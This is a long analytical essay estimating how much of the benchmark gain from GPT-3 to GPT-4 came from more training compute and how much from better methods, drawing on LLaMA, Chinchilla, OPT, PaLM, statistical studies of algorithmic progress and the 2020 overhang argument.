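Meta released LLaMA a few weeks before GPT-4, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and trained it only on public text. Training LLaMA-13B took a quarter of GPT-3's compute, but it scored three points higher on MMLU and beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which Touvron and colleagues list both models. GPT-3 scored slightly higher on the other two.

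Most of the margins are narrow, such as 0.3 points on HellaSwag. The widest, 17.6 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), is probably misleading. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) observe in *OPT* that GPT-3 did little better there than a program that always gives the more common answer. GPT-3 may simply have failed to use the format.

The LLaMA models can be used to estimate a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times less compute a newer recipe needs to match GPT-3. On each test, GPT-3's score falls between those of two LLaMA models, and a line between them gives the compute the LLaMA recipe would need to reach that score. On MMLU it would need about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, 4.8 times less than GPT-3 used. The same calculation gives a gain of 4.3 on HellaSwag, 2.4 on PIQA and nearly 8 on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. With a 65-fold increase in compute and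 a gain of 2.4 to 8, compute would account for 67 to 83% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. This estimate covers only the pretraining methods that Meta used, and only at the level of GPT-3's scores.

A better balance of model size and data explains some of the gain, but not most of it. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.05 for a model with LLaMA-13B's size and amount of text, and 2.01 for one with GPT-3's, so balance alone would have left LLaMA-13B slightly behind GPT-3. According to the formula, closing that gap takes about 2.9 times the compute, so better text and design must have been worth roughly that much. LLaMA uses rotary encoding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, whose separate gains multiply to 1.84 in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. That leaves a factor of at least 1.6 for better data, a little below the 2 to 3 that the data experiments suggest.

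### More compute with the same recipe

Google trained PaLM in three sizes on the same text, which makes it one of the cleanest public tests of scale. The 540-billion-parameter version used 8.6 times as much compute as the 62-billion-parameter version, and the MMLU score rose from 53.7 to 69.3, or about five points per doubling of compute. The HumanEval score rose from 15.9 to 26.2, but the HellaSwag score rose only from 79.7 to 83.4.

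The PaLM comparison probably understates what compute can do, because Google used all the extra compute to make the model larger, which left it with only 1.4 training tokens per parameter. LLaMA-33B and LLaMA-65B were also trained on the same text as each other, and doubling the compute raised the score by 5.6 points. GPT-4 used about six doublings more compute than GPT-3, so at five to six points per doubling, compute alone would have added 30 to 36 of the 42.5 points. This assumes that extra compute would have raised scores as steadily with GPT-3's methods as with these newer ones, which nobody has tested.

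Comparing models within one family can also correct a wrong guess about method. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because the model reads only from left to right, and they proposed training a large model that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads only from left to right. It scored at chance with 62 billion parameters but clearly above chance with 540 billion, so Wei, Tay and colleagues concluded that greater scale was enough to improve the result without changing the reading order. However, Zhang and colleagues found that their copies of the GPT-3 models always beat GPT-3 on this test, and they doubt the published GPT-3 scores.

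### Chinchilla and more than half of the rise

Chinchilla scored 23.7 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with 1.8 times the compute. That is 56% of the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with less than one of the six doublings in compute between them. Taken at face value, this means methods known in March 2022 had already produced most of the improvement.

Other tests do not support this. The table below adds LLaMA-33B, which used slightly less compute than GPT-3, so any improvement over GPT-3 comes from method rather than more compute.

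| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA-33B | Chinchilla | GPT-4 | Share of the rise, LLaMA-33B | Share of the rise, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9 | 57.8 | 67.6 | 86.4 | 33% | 56% |
| HumanEval | 0 | 21.7 | – | 67.0 | 32% | – |
| WinoGrande | 70.2 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 87.5 | 34% | 27% |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 82.8 | 80.8 | 95.3 | 24% | 12% |

On WinoGrande and HellaSwag, Chinchilla closes much less of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The prompts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because GPT-4's prompts included solved examples on these two tests and the other models' prompts did not. Five examples raised PaLM's WinoGrande score from 81.1 to 85.1. If they raised GPT-4's score by the same amount, Chinchilla's share on WinoGrande would be 35% instead of 27%, still well below 56%.

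Hoffmann and colleagues report one other large gain over GPT-3, from 46.8 to 82.3 on the harder half of RACE, a set of English reading exams. They warn that the scores are not comparable because they used a different prompt format. LLaMA-65B, which Meta tested the way OpenAI had tested GPT-3, scored 51.6.

Gopher helps to explain why MMLU stands out. It already scored 16.1 points above GPT-3, although DeepMind trained it on the same number of tokens and it was just as short of data for its size. Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data accounts for only the remaining 7.6 points of its lead over GPT-3. At five to six points per doubling, Gopher's extra compute would explain about five of the 16. Touvron and colleagues suggest that books explain much of the rest. Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were trained on up to two terabytes of books, while LLaMA was trained on 177 gigabytes of books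 and academic papers. The books explanation fits the other scores, since Gopher and GPT-3 score within half a point of each other on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

LLaMA-33B is therefore the better guide, and its share of the gain stays between a quarter and a third on all four tests. These shares measure the effect of the new methods at GPT-3's compute budget. The methods' share would be larger if measured after the increase in compute, provided that they, like the Chinchilla allocation, help more in larger runs. Meta's recipe was also not the best of its time for MMLU, since LLaMA-65B scored four points lower than Chinchilla. The comparison also covers only base models, and when Meta briefly tuned LLaMA-65B on instructions, its MMLU score rose from 63.4 to 68.9.

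### OPT and BLOOM, two models of GPT-3's size

OPT-175B was Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues copied GPT-3's size and most of its settings from OpenAI's paper, but trained on their own collection of books, news, web pages and Reddit discussions. The collection had only about 180 billion tokens, so a full run of 300 billion tokens repeated some of the text.

Without solved examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tests and did worse on three. On the other three, both models' results were erratic. With examples, OPT's average fell behind GPT-3's. Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service on one reading test where OPT lagged, and could not reproduce GPT-3's published score. OPT was much better at recognising hate speech, perhaps because its training data included so much unmoderated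 social media.

Touvron and colleagues did not test OPT-175B on MMLU, but they list a score of 26.1 for the 30-billion-parameter OPT, which is about the same as random guessing. LLaMA-7B scored 35.1 and was trained with less compute than OPT-175B.

BigScience, an open research collaboration, built BLOOM. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes the experiments BigScience used to choose the model's design. The researchers started from GPT-3's settings, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 112 billion tokens each, and found that varied, high-quality text improved results on unfamiliar tasks. *BLOOM* (2022) then presented a model one billion parameters larger than GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues consider neither OPT nor BLOOM competitive with PaLM-62B, which took no more compute than either. BLOOM falls short partly because it was designed to be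 multilingual, so some of its training was on languages that English tests do not cover.

Zhang and colleagues published a log of the problems they met, which includes some of the know-how that a list of settings leaves out. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. The loss repeatedly shot up, and the team learned to resume from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate. They tried a simpler training algorithm partway through but gave it up when progress stalled. They also dropped parts of the Pile that had made training unstable in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. At the speed they report, 300 billion tokens should have taken 25 days on their 992 chips, but Touvron and colleagues put the run at 34 days.

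OpenAI must have solved similar problems for GPT-3 two years earlier, and it did not release its software. It also chose its training text well enough that a later team with more public data available could not clearly do better. GPT-3 thus relied on methods that its paper does not describe. An estimate of progress that starts from a copy like OPT would understate 2020 performance and overstate the gains from later methods.

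OPT's training text alone could also explain its weaknesses, without any lack of know-how. Zhang and colleagues themselves guess that PaLM did better mainly because its data was better and more varied. In either case, a model's release date is a poor guide to its methods. PaLM-62B, OPT and BLOOM used similar compute and appeared in that order within seven months, but PaLM-62B did best on English tests.

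### A model of 2025 with GPT-3's compute

Epoch AI makes a similar comparison over a longer period. It finds that gpt-oss-20b, a small downloadable model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute. Epoch AI then uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much compute those models would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimate implies that methods improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

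Over 34 months, such a rate would compound to a factor of 7 to 95. The lower end agrees with the largest LLaMA gain, while at the upper end methods would account for slightly more than half of the gain. But gpt-oss-20b benefits from two things that OpenAI could not have used in the same way before March 2023.

Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI first released such models in 2024. Epoch AI bases its comparison line only on models without this training, so the entire benefit counts as better method. Reasoning also shifts some computation from training to use, which the measure of training compute excludes.

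The other is distillation. By 2025 OpenAI had much stronger models that could write or check training material for a small one, an advantage that GPT-4 did not have. How far OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-20b is uncertain. The comparison does show that a model trained with GPT-3's compute was never limited to an MMLU score near GPT-3's. LLaMA-33B's score of 57.8 is much better evidence of what developers could do with that much compute by early 2023.

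### Test questions in the training text

A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions, which researchers call contamination. The risk is higher for newer models. MMLU, for example, appeared in 2020, after GPT-3, and copies and discussions of it have since spread across the web.

Brown and colleagues looked for overlaps between GPT-3's training text and its tests, then rescored the model on the questions without any. They flagged more than half of the questions on a quarter of the tests, but most scores barely changed. They marked the PIQA results as suspect and left out some tests because too few clean questions remained. OpenAI found about 0.6% of MMLU in GPT-4's training text. For the exams written for humans, it scored GPT-4 with and without the questions found in the training text and reported the lower result.

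A search for matching text can miss paraphrased questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) flagged 13.8% of a sample of 513 MMLU questions and estimated that contamination adds three to five points, depending on the subject area. In a second test, six recent models answered 100 questions reworded to refer to the subject indirectly. Their accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics.

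If GPT-4 had gained seven points from memorization and GPT-3 none, contamination would explain about a sixth of the rise on MMLU. That estimate is probably too high, because an indirect question is also harder for a model that has never seen the original, and the six models are newer than GPT-4. LLaMA is less exposed to contamination than most models, because the raw web crawls that make up two thirds of its training text date from 2017 to 2020, and few of those pages can contain copies of MMLU. Its lead over GPT-3 is therefore unlikely to come mainly from memorization.

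### Why percentage points are a poor unit

Even clean scores are hard to divide between compute and methods, because a test has a floor and a ceiling. On MMLU, guessing earns 25% and human experts average about 90%. A point gained near either end may take far more progress than a point in the middle, and GPT-3 and Chinchilla are both in the range where scores rise quickly. Wei, Tay and colleagues show that the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families stayed at the level of guessing up to about 10²² FLOP of training compute and then improved quickly.

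Chinchilla's share of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is smaller when measured by the proportional reduction in errors than by percentage points gained. GPT-3 got 56.1% of the questions wrong, Chinchilla 32.4% and GPT-4 13.6%. Chinchilla therefore cut errors by a factor of 1.7, and GPT-4 cut the remainder by a factor of 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, Chinchilla's share is 39%, compared with 56% in percentage points. Both measures are valid, and nothing about the test favours either.

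A score can also stay flat while a model improves. On six tasks from BIG-bench, Wei, Tay and colleagues found that as small models grew, they gave steadily more probability to the right answer, although their accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy rises only when the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong ones. PaLM's smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 25.4% on MMLU, about what guessing would score. LLaMA-7B took about the same compute and scored 35.1%, so its recipe was clearly better, but we can't tell how much better from the ten-point difference.

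The compute-equivalent gain avoids the choice between measuring improvement in points and measuring it in errors. But estimating it requires several models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Few laboratories published enough such models, so statistical studies pool models from many developers.

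## Statistical estimates from hundreds of models

Many laboratories have published models along with their size, amount of training text and test scores. Statistical studies use these results to estimate how much better a model of a given size tends to be if it comes out a year later. The studies don't need matched pairs of models, but their estimates depend heavily on the formula they assume for how size, data and date together affect the score.

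### One formula for 231 models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected over 400 language models from around 200 papers and found the necessary details for 231 of them. Each had a perplexity score on one of three standard texts, two from Wikipedia and one from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

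They then took the Chinchilla formula and made both of its penalties shrink with time:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the publication date in years. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Most versions leave out the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

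According to this formula, a later model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. Effective parameters grow at a yearly rate of a/α, and effective data at b/β. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. For example, if methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

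Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. Some let only one of the two penalties shrink, some had separate constants for each test text, and some let the exponents α and β change over time. To choose among them, they left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing score. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out scores. The versions with changing exponents did almost as well, at 88 to 91%, so we can't tell from these data whether newer methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale or save more in larger models.

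### The 8-month halving and its two intervals

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, falling by almost a factor of three a year. Their March 2024 preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year gives 2 to 22 months. Its abstract reports this as a 90% interval, but the main text gives almost the same range, 1.7 to 22.5 months, as a 95% interval.

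The two published intervals measure different kinds of uncertainty. The preprint's interval is close to the one for the preferred formula alone, 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version's interval pools many versions of the formula, so it includes uncertainty about which one is right. This wider interval suits the question better, since nobody knows the right formula. The preprint also pooled its ten best versions and found a range of 1.5 to 17.6 months, but left that range out of its abstract. The preferred formula's own estimate fell from 8.4 months in the preprint to 6.1 in the conference version.

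### Applying the rate to GPT-3 and GPT-4

About 33.5 months passed between the presentation of GPT-3 and the release of GPT-4. If new methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8 months, they would have increased effective compute by a factor of 18, or 4.2 doublings. Compute itself grew by a factor of 65, or 6.0 doublings. On this estimate, compute supplied 6.0 of the 10.2 doublings in effective compute, or 59%.

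The table repeats the calculation for other halving times.

| Halving time | Where it comes from | Gain from methods | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | lower end, conference version | 110,000 | 26% |
| 5 months | lower end, preprint | 104 | 47% |
| 6.1 months | preferred formula, conference version | 45 | 52% |
| 8 months | main result | 18 | 59% |
| 14 months | upper end, preprint | 5.3 | 72% |
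| 22 months | upper end, conference version | 2.9 | 80% |

The 110,000-fold improvement in the top row isn't believable, because it would mean that a developer in March 2023 could have matched GPT-3 with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one A100 chip running at its peak speed performs in under three hours. Ho and colleagues are themselves sceptical of such fast rates. The comparison of LLaMA with GPT-3 gave a 2.4- to 8-fold gain, or a halving time of roughly 11 to 27 months. That fits the lower half of the table better, although Meta's methods were not the best of their time on every test.

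Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute affects the estimate less than uncertainty about the halving time. With a halving time of 8 months, compute's share of the gain rises only from 51% to 65% as the assumed ratio of GPT-4's compute to GPT-3's increases from 20 to 200.

The 8-month rate also needs two opposing adjustments for this period. It is an average over 2012 to 2023, which includes the introduction of the Transformer, and GPT-3 already used that architecture. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was equivalent to a 9.6-fold increase in compute, out of about 22,000-fold from all methods since 2014. Without it, the halving time would be nearly 10 months and the share of compute about 64%. However, they found no sign that progress slowed after 2018, though their test could have missed a modest change.

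The other adjustment concerns the Chinchilla allocation. The formula takes parameters and tokens as separate inputs, so it counts the gain from balancing them better as scale instead of method. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinchilla result was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress, which is a factor of 2 to 4 at one doubling every 8 months. If OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, methods improved by a factor of 36 to 73, and compute's share of the gain falls to between 49 and 54%.

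### The 93% result for earlier models

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the improvement between pairs of well-known models. Between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3, they attribute 63.1% of the gain to more parameters and 29.7% to more data, so scale accounts for about 93%. The preprint's figures are 56.8% and 35.9%, which give the same total. Across all the pairs they considered, they attribute 60 to 95% of the gain to scale.

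The 93% does not cover the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because the table of pairs stops before GPT-4. The latest model in the table is Gopher, from 2021, and the share attributed to scale between 2018 and Gopher is lower, at 87%. The researchers offer the table only as an illustration, because it uses single best estimates without margins of error.

The 93% is also a share of the fall in predicted perplexity, whereas the 59% is a share of the doublings in effective compute. At the 8-month rate, algorithmic progress supplies three doublings in two years. For compute to supply 93% of all the doublings, it would have had to double about 40 times, a trillionfold increase. The 2018 model would then have been trained with only about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which an A100 can perform in a thousandth of a second.

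Scale's share is large because the fitted formula attributes nearly all progress in methods to more efficient use of data and almost none to more efficient use of parameters. Growth in parameters accounts for most of the predicted improvement between the 2018 Transformer and GPT-3, so better use of data gets little credit. A co-author of the study has since written in Epoch AI's essay on software progress that small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse this split between data and parameters. The overall halving time was much more stable.

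The formula also doesn't account for the methods used in a particular model, so it assigns GPT-3 the average efficiency for its publication date. Even if the table extended to GPT-4, it would mostly reflect the time between the two models.

### Compute and methods that grow together

Developers increased compute and improved their methods in the same years, which makes the two effects hard to separate, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. If every model from 2022 had used ten times the compute of every model from 2020, the data would fit great progress in methods with weak returns to compute just as well as little progress in methods with strong returns to compute. An estimate is possible because laboratories released both large and small models in the same year, especially after 2018. Researchers can therefore compare a small model from 2022 with a large one from 2019, but compute and methods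 still improved together overall, which makes the results noisy.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula gives every laboratory the same efficiency at a given date, although some plainly have better methods. A laboratory also decides how much compute or data to use after learning from small experiments how good its methods are, and this choice can bias the estimate in either direction.

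The formula underestimates progress in methods if the laboratories with the best methods also run the largest training jobs. Their models are good for both reasons, but the formula includes only size, so it attributes too much of the gain to scale. It overestimates progress in methods if laboratories with better methods train on less data because they can lead the market without more. Whitfill tested this with simulated scores in which methods improved by 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

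Whitfill also roughly estimates the size of the bias. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent for data, β, at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is about nine times too high. The halving time would then be 72 months instead of 8. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, new methods would have multiplied effective compute by only 1.4, and compute would account for 93% of the growth in effective compute.

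The gap between the two exponents probably has a simpler cause, though. The formula used in the experiments has a separate term for the loss that no model can remove. Ho and colleagues mostly left that term out, which makes the same curve look much flatter. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, 1% more data would have lowered GPT-3's total loss by only 0.024%, and that of a well-balanced model trained on ten billion tokens by about 0.06%. The fitted exponent of 0.04 lies between the two, so it need not be a sign of bias. Leaving out the term should also shrink the measured effect of each passing year in about the same proportion, so the ratio should barely change. Ho and colleagues report that their halving times stayed the same when they put the term back.

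Whitfill calls the factor of nine a "first-pass" estimate and notes that the two studies could differ for many other reasons. The objection to a single efficiency level remains, and the direction of the bias is unknown. The Epoch AI author concedes the objection, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different approaches give similar rates. This agreement is only partly reassuring, since nearly all of those approaches rely on released models whose developers chose how much compute to use.

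### Gains the formula leaves out

Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining. They measured how well models predict Wikipedia and similar text, so their estimates leave out instruction tuning, RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting. The compute-equivalent gain from these methods ranges from none to several thousand-fold, depending on the test. On a test where they added a further 10-fold gain, the total gain from new methods over the period would be 180-fold, and compute's share of the overall improvement would fall from 59% to 45%. On the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI gave GPT-4 before and after RLHF, the adjustment would be close to zero.

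The formula captures gains from better training text but cannot separate them from those from better use of the same text. This does not matter here because both count as new methods.

Progress may also not have followed a fixed yearly rate. Gundlach and colleagues argue that growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress, because switching from LSTMs to Transformers saves more compute in larger models. In that case, a laboratory that had stopped adding compute would have seen the compute it needed fall much more slowly than by half every 8 months.

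### 809 models from late 2022 onwards

In a newer study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) dropped the assumption that all developers are equally efficient. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test related to MMLU. They corrected each score for guessing and converted the result, p, into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100%. They explained each model's log-odds as the sum of four parts: training compute, progress shared by all developers in a given period, a fixed advantage for each developer, and a remainder specific to the model.

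For the best models, they attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute, rounded from 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period in their data, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. Performance rose by 2.5 points in log-odds between these two models. Compute alone would have added 2.9, and shared progress and developers' own advantages another 1.0, but GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute and developer.

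Between the first period, centred on about April 2023, and the last, centred on about November 2024, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given performance halves in just under 7 months, slightly faster than in Ho and colleagues' main result. Compute still accounts for most of the gain at the frontier because it grew almost 5,000-fold between the two top models. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 it grew 65-fold, so the same rate of shared progress would mean that compute accounted for only about 55% of the gain.

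In the regression, however, all of the progress came between the first period and the second, which began in October 2023, with none after that. A monthly rate that averages this jump with the later plateau is therefore doubtful, and applying it to earlier years is more doubtful still.

Some of the compute figures are also weak. The paper relies on an outside website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, roughly 190 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too high, the analysis attributes too much of that model's score to compute and underestimates its efficiency. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without that website's figures, which removed 16 models, and compute remained the main factor at the frontier.

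The study overlaps only the last five months of the period from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and it evidently doesn't include the original GPT-4, since that model would have easily beaten Llama 2 70B. But its estimate of the effect of compute can still be applied to GPT-3 and GPT-4. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 points of log-odds on MMLU-Pro, so the 65-fold increase between the two models would add 1.43. Their scores on MMLU, corrected for guessing, rose by 2.6 points of log-odds. If compute worked equally well on both tests, it would explain 55% of that rise. The paper's estimate for major developers' larger models is lower, at 0.47 points per tenfold increase, which would reduce the share to 33%.

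Developers differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft, which mostly released small models, used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. This supports Whitfill's criticism that no single level of efficiency applies at a given date, and an industry average may therefore be a poor guide to OpenAI's efficiency.

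### Joining many tests into one scale

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried to get around the floor and ceiling of any single test by joining many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and assumed that

score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty, s how sharply scores rise with capability on that test, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65.

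To separate the effects of compute and methods, the researchers first compared models within families that share a training recipe. This largely avoids the problem that compute and methods rise together. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Each doubling of compute raised capability by about 0.12 units on average. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the capability of leading models and found that methods added about 0.30 units a year, equivalent to a sixfold fall in required compute every year.

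At that rate, methods would have added 0.83 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and six doublings of compute would have added 0.70, or 46% of the total. But the sixfold rate is uncertain, mainly because the three model families give different estimates. The rate is 5 times a year using only the first LLaMA family, 4 using LLaMA 2 and 20 using LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. The authors are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

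The rate may also be too high for 2020 to 2023. The same paper finds that leading models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. At the earlier pace, the total gain over 33.5 months would be 0.98 units, and the 0.70 from compute would be 71% of it. The change of pace is uncertain, since the method used to detect it also found a change in 38% of simulated cases that had none. Still, the paper's figures support a compute share of 46% if the calculation starts from its yearly rate for methods, and 71% if it starts from the overall rate for leading models.

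### Faster rates after GPT-4

Later estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly developers reduced the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. Its median estimate is a 16-fold reduction per year, and its weighted average is about 60-fold. The rates for different capability levels range from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold.

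These rates are weak evidence about GPT-4, which advanced the frontier. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable and can use distillation. The figures also include gains from tuning and reasoning training. Mertens and colleagues found a similar contrast in their own data. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, but shared progress across the whole sample amounted to a factor of only 7.5.

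### Informal tallies

In a widely read informal estimate from 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner credited compute with 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of progress between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He put progress in methods at about half an order of magnitude a year, which comes to 1.4 over the period. Compute would then account for 52 to 59% of the total. His rate for methods draws on Epoch AI's work, so this range is not independent support for the 59% above. He put chat tuning, chain-of-thought prompting and tool use in a separate category and did not convert them into compute.

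Another informal argument, made shortly after GPT-4's release, was that methods had begun to outpace compute. It started from image recognition, where OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 model had fallen 44-fold in about seven years, halving every 16 months. A later study estimated a halving time of 9 months for image models, while the compute used for the largest models was doubling only about every 10 months. For language models, the argument relied on a guess that Chinchilla was worth at least a factor of 4, plus unmeasured gains from prompting and tuning.

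The argument's weakest assumption is how fast compute grew. OpenAI's compute doubled every 5.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, nearly twice as fast as assumed, so it grew by a factor of 65. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 months, new methods gave a factor of 13 over the same period. Multiplying by 4 for Chinchilla gives 53, slightly below 65. Methods contributed more than compute only if prompting and tuning add more than the remaining difference, which they do on some tests but not on others.

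The starting figure from image recognition also depends on which model researchers try to match. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that this choice could change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten. If the target is low, an old design can reach it with a little more compute, so methods look unimportant, but if the target is high, the old design might need enormously more, which can make methods look responsible for almost everything. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the same problem for language models, where researchers could measure either the extra compute that old methods need to match new ones or the compute that new methods save in matching old ones. The comparison with LLaMA measures the saving at GPT-3's level. The extra compute that GPT-3's methods would have needed to reach GPT-4's level may be much larger, but the statistical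 studies assume that the two are equal.

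## Whether the gains were already available in 2020

The catch-up claim is that developers could already have achieved most of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 in 2020, and that they spent the next three years doing so. If GPT-4 used up a backlog of available improvements, later progress should have been slower, however the gain divides between compute and methods. The claim therefore matters to anyone who extrapolates from this period.

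The claim rests on four premises:

- Researchers already knew the methods.
- Developers could afford the compute.
- They could foresee that the spending would pay off.
- The gains came from acting on these opportunities, and not from new ones that appeared after 2020.

### The overhang argument of 2020

In July 2020, Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, made an early case for the claim in a post titled *Are we in an AI overhang?* He defined an overhang as a period in which people could build a far more powerful system but don't, because nobody has realised it is possible. When someone does build it, it is much more capable than people expected.

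Jones's argument was mainly about money. He estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so they could easily afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger. Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones considered much further from paying off. He expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, on timelines of months.

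Jones also looked for limits other than money. He estimated that scaling GPT-3 up by a factor of 1,000 would require about 10 trillion tokens of text, and thought that the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. He was less confident about connecting hundreds of thousands of chips, which might need new algorithms and more than a few months of work.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, took a similar view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he first published in 2020 and has since revised. The hypothesis is that simple neural networks will become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. Branwen pointed out that training GPT-3 had taken only about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. GPT-3's design dated from 2018 and had known flaws, so he saw room to improve methods as well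 as to add compute.

He thought models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of chips and cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. The forecast was good if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, as Erdil says, and cost about $50 million, as Davidson and colleagues report.

Jones and Branwen disagreed about how other companies would react. Branwen doubted that many would change their research plans. In a comment under Jones's post, he explained why Google had not already built such a model. Google Brain, one of the company's two AI laboratories, preferred work that could soon go into a product. DeepMind, the other, expected to build intelligence piece by piece, using the brain as a guide. In Branwen's view, OpenAI's rivals had the money and could have copied the methods, but did not believe that scaling would work.

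### The methods known by May 2020

The table sorts seven methods by what researchers knew when OpenAI presented GPT-3.

| Method | First appeared | Status in May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Known and used in GPT-3 |
| Mixture of experts in large language models | 2017 | Known, untried in a general-purpose model like GPT-3 |
| RLHF | 2017, applied to language in 2019–2020 | Known, untried at GPT-3's scale |
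| Large-scale training on program code (Codex) | 2021 | Known, untried at GPT-3's scale |
| Instruction tuning on many tasks | 2021 | Not yet known |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | Not yet known |
| Chinchilla allocation | 2022 | Not yet known |

The comparison excludes the Transformer because GPT-3 already used it. In 2020, researchers knew three of the other six methods in some form and had yet to discover the remaining three. The line between the two groups is a little blurred. For example, programmers were already using autocomplete tools built on small language models trained on code, and some researchers had trained one model on several tasks at once before anyone spoke of instruction tuning.

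Getting a known method to work in a large model also took a long time. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) describes how this went for RLHF. Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. In mid-2017 he tried it on an LSTM language model, but the results did not look good enough to pursue at larger scale. He hoped to have a version for modern language models in the first half of 2018, but his team finished its first such project only in 2019, after building a lot of software for training and running the models. InstructGPT came out in January 2022, so OpenAI took more than four years to go from a working demonstration to a 175-billion-parameter product.

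Instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting work best in large models, and before GPT-3, researchers had hardly any general-purpose language models big enough to show either effect. GPT-3 and its imitators made it possible to discover these methods, so the methods were not already available in 2020.

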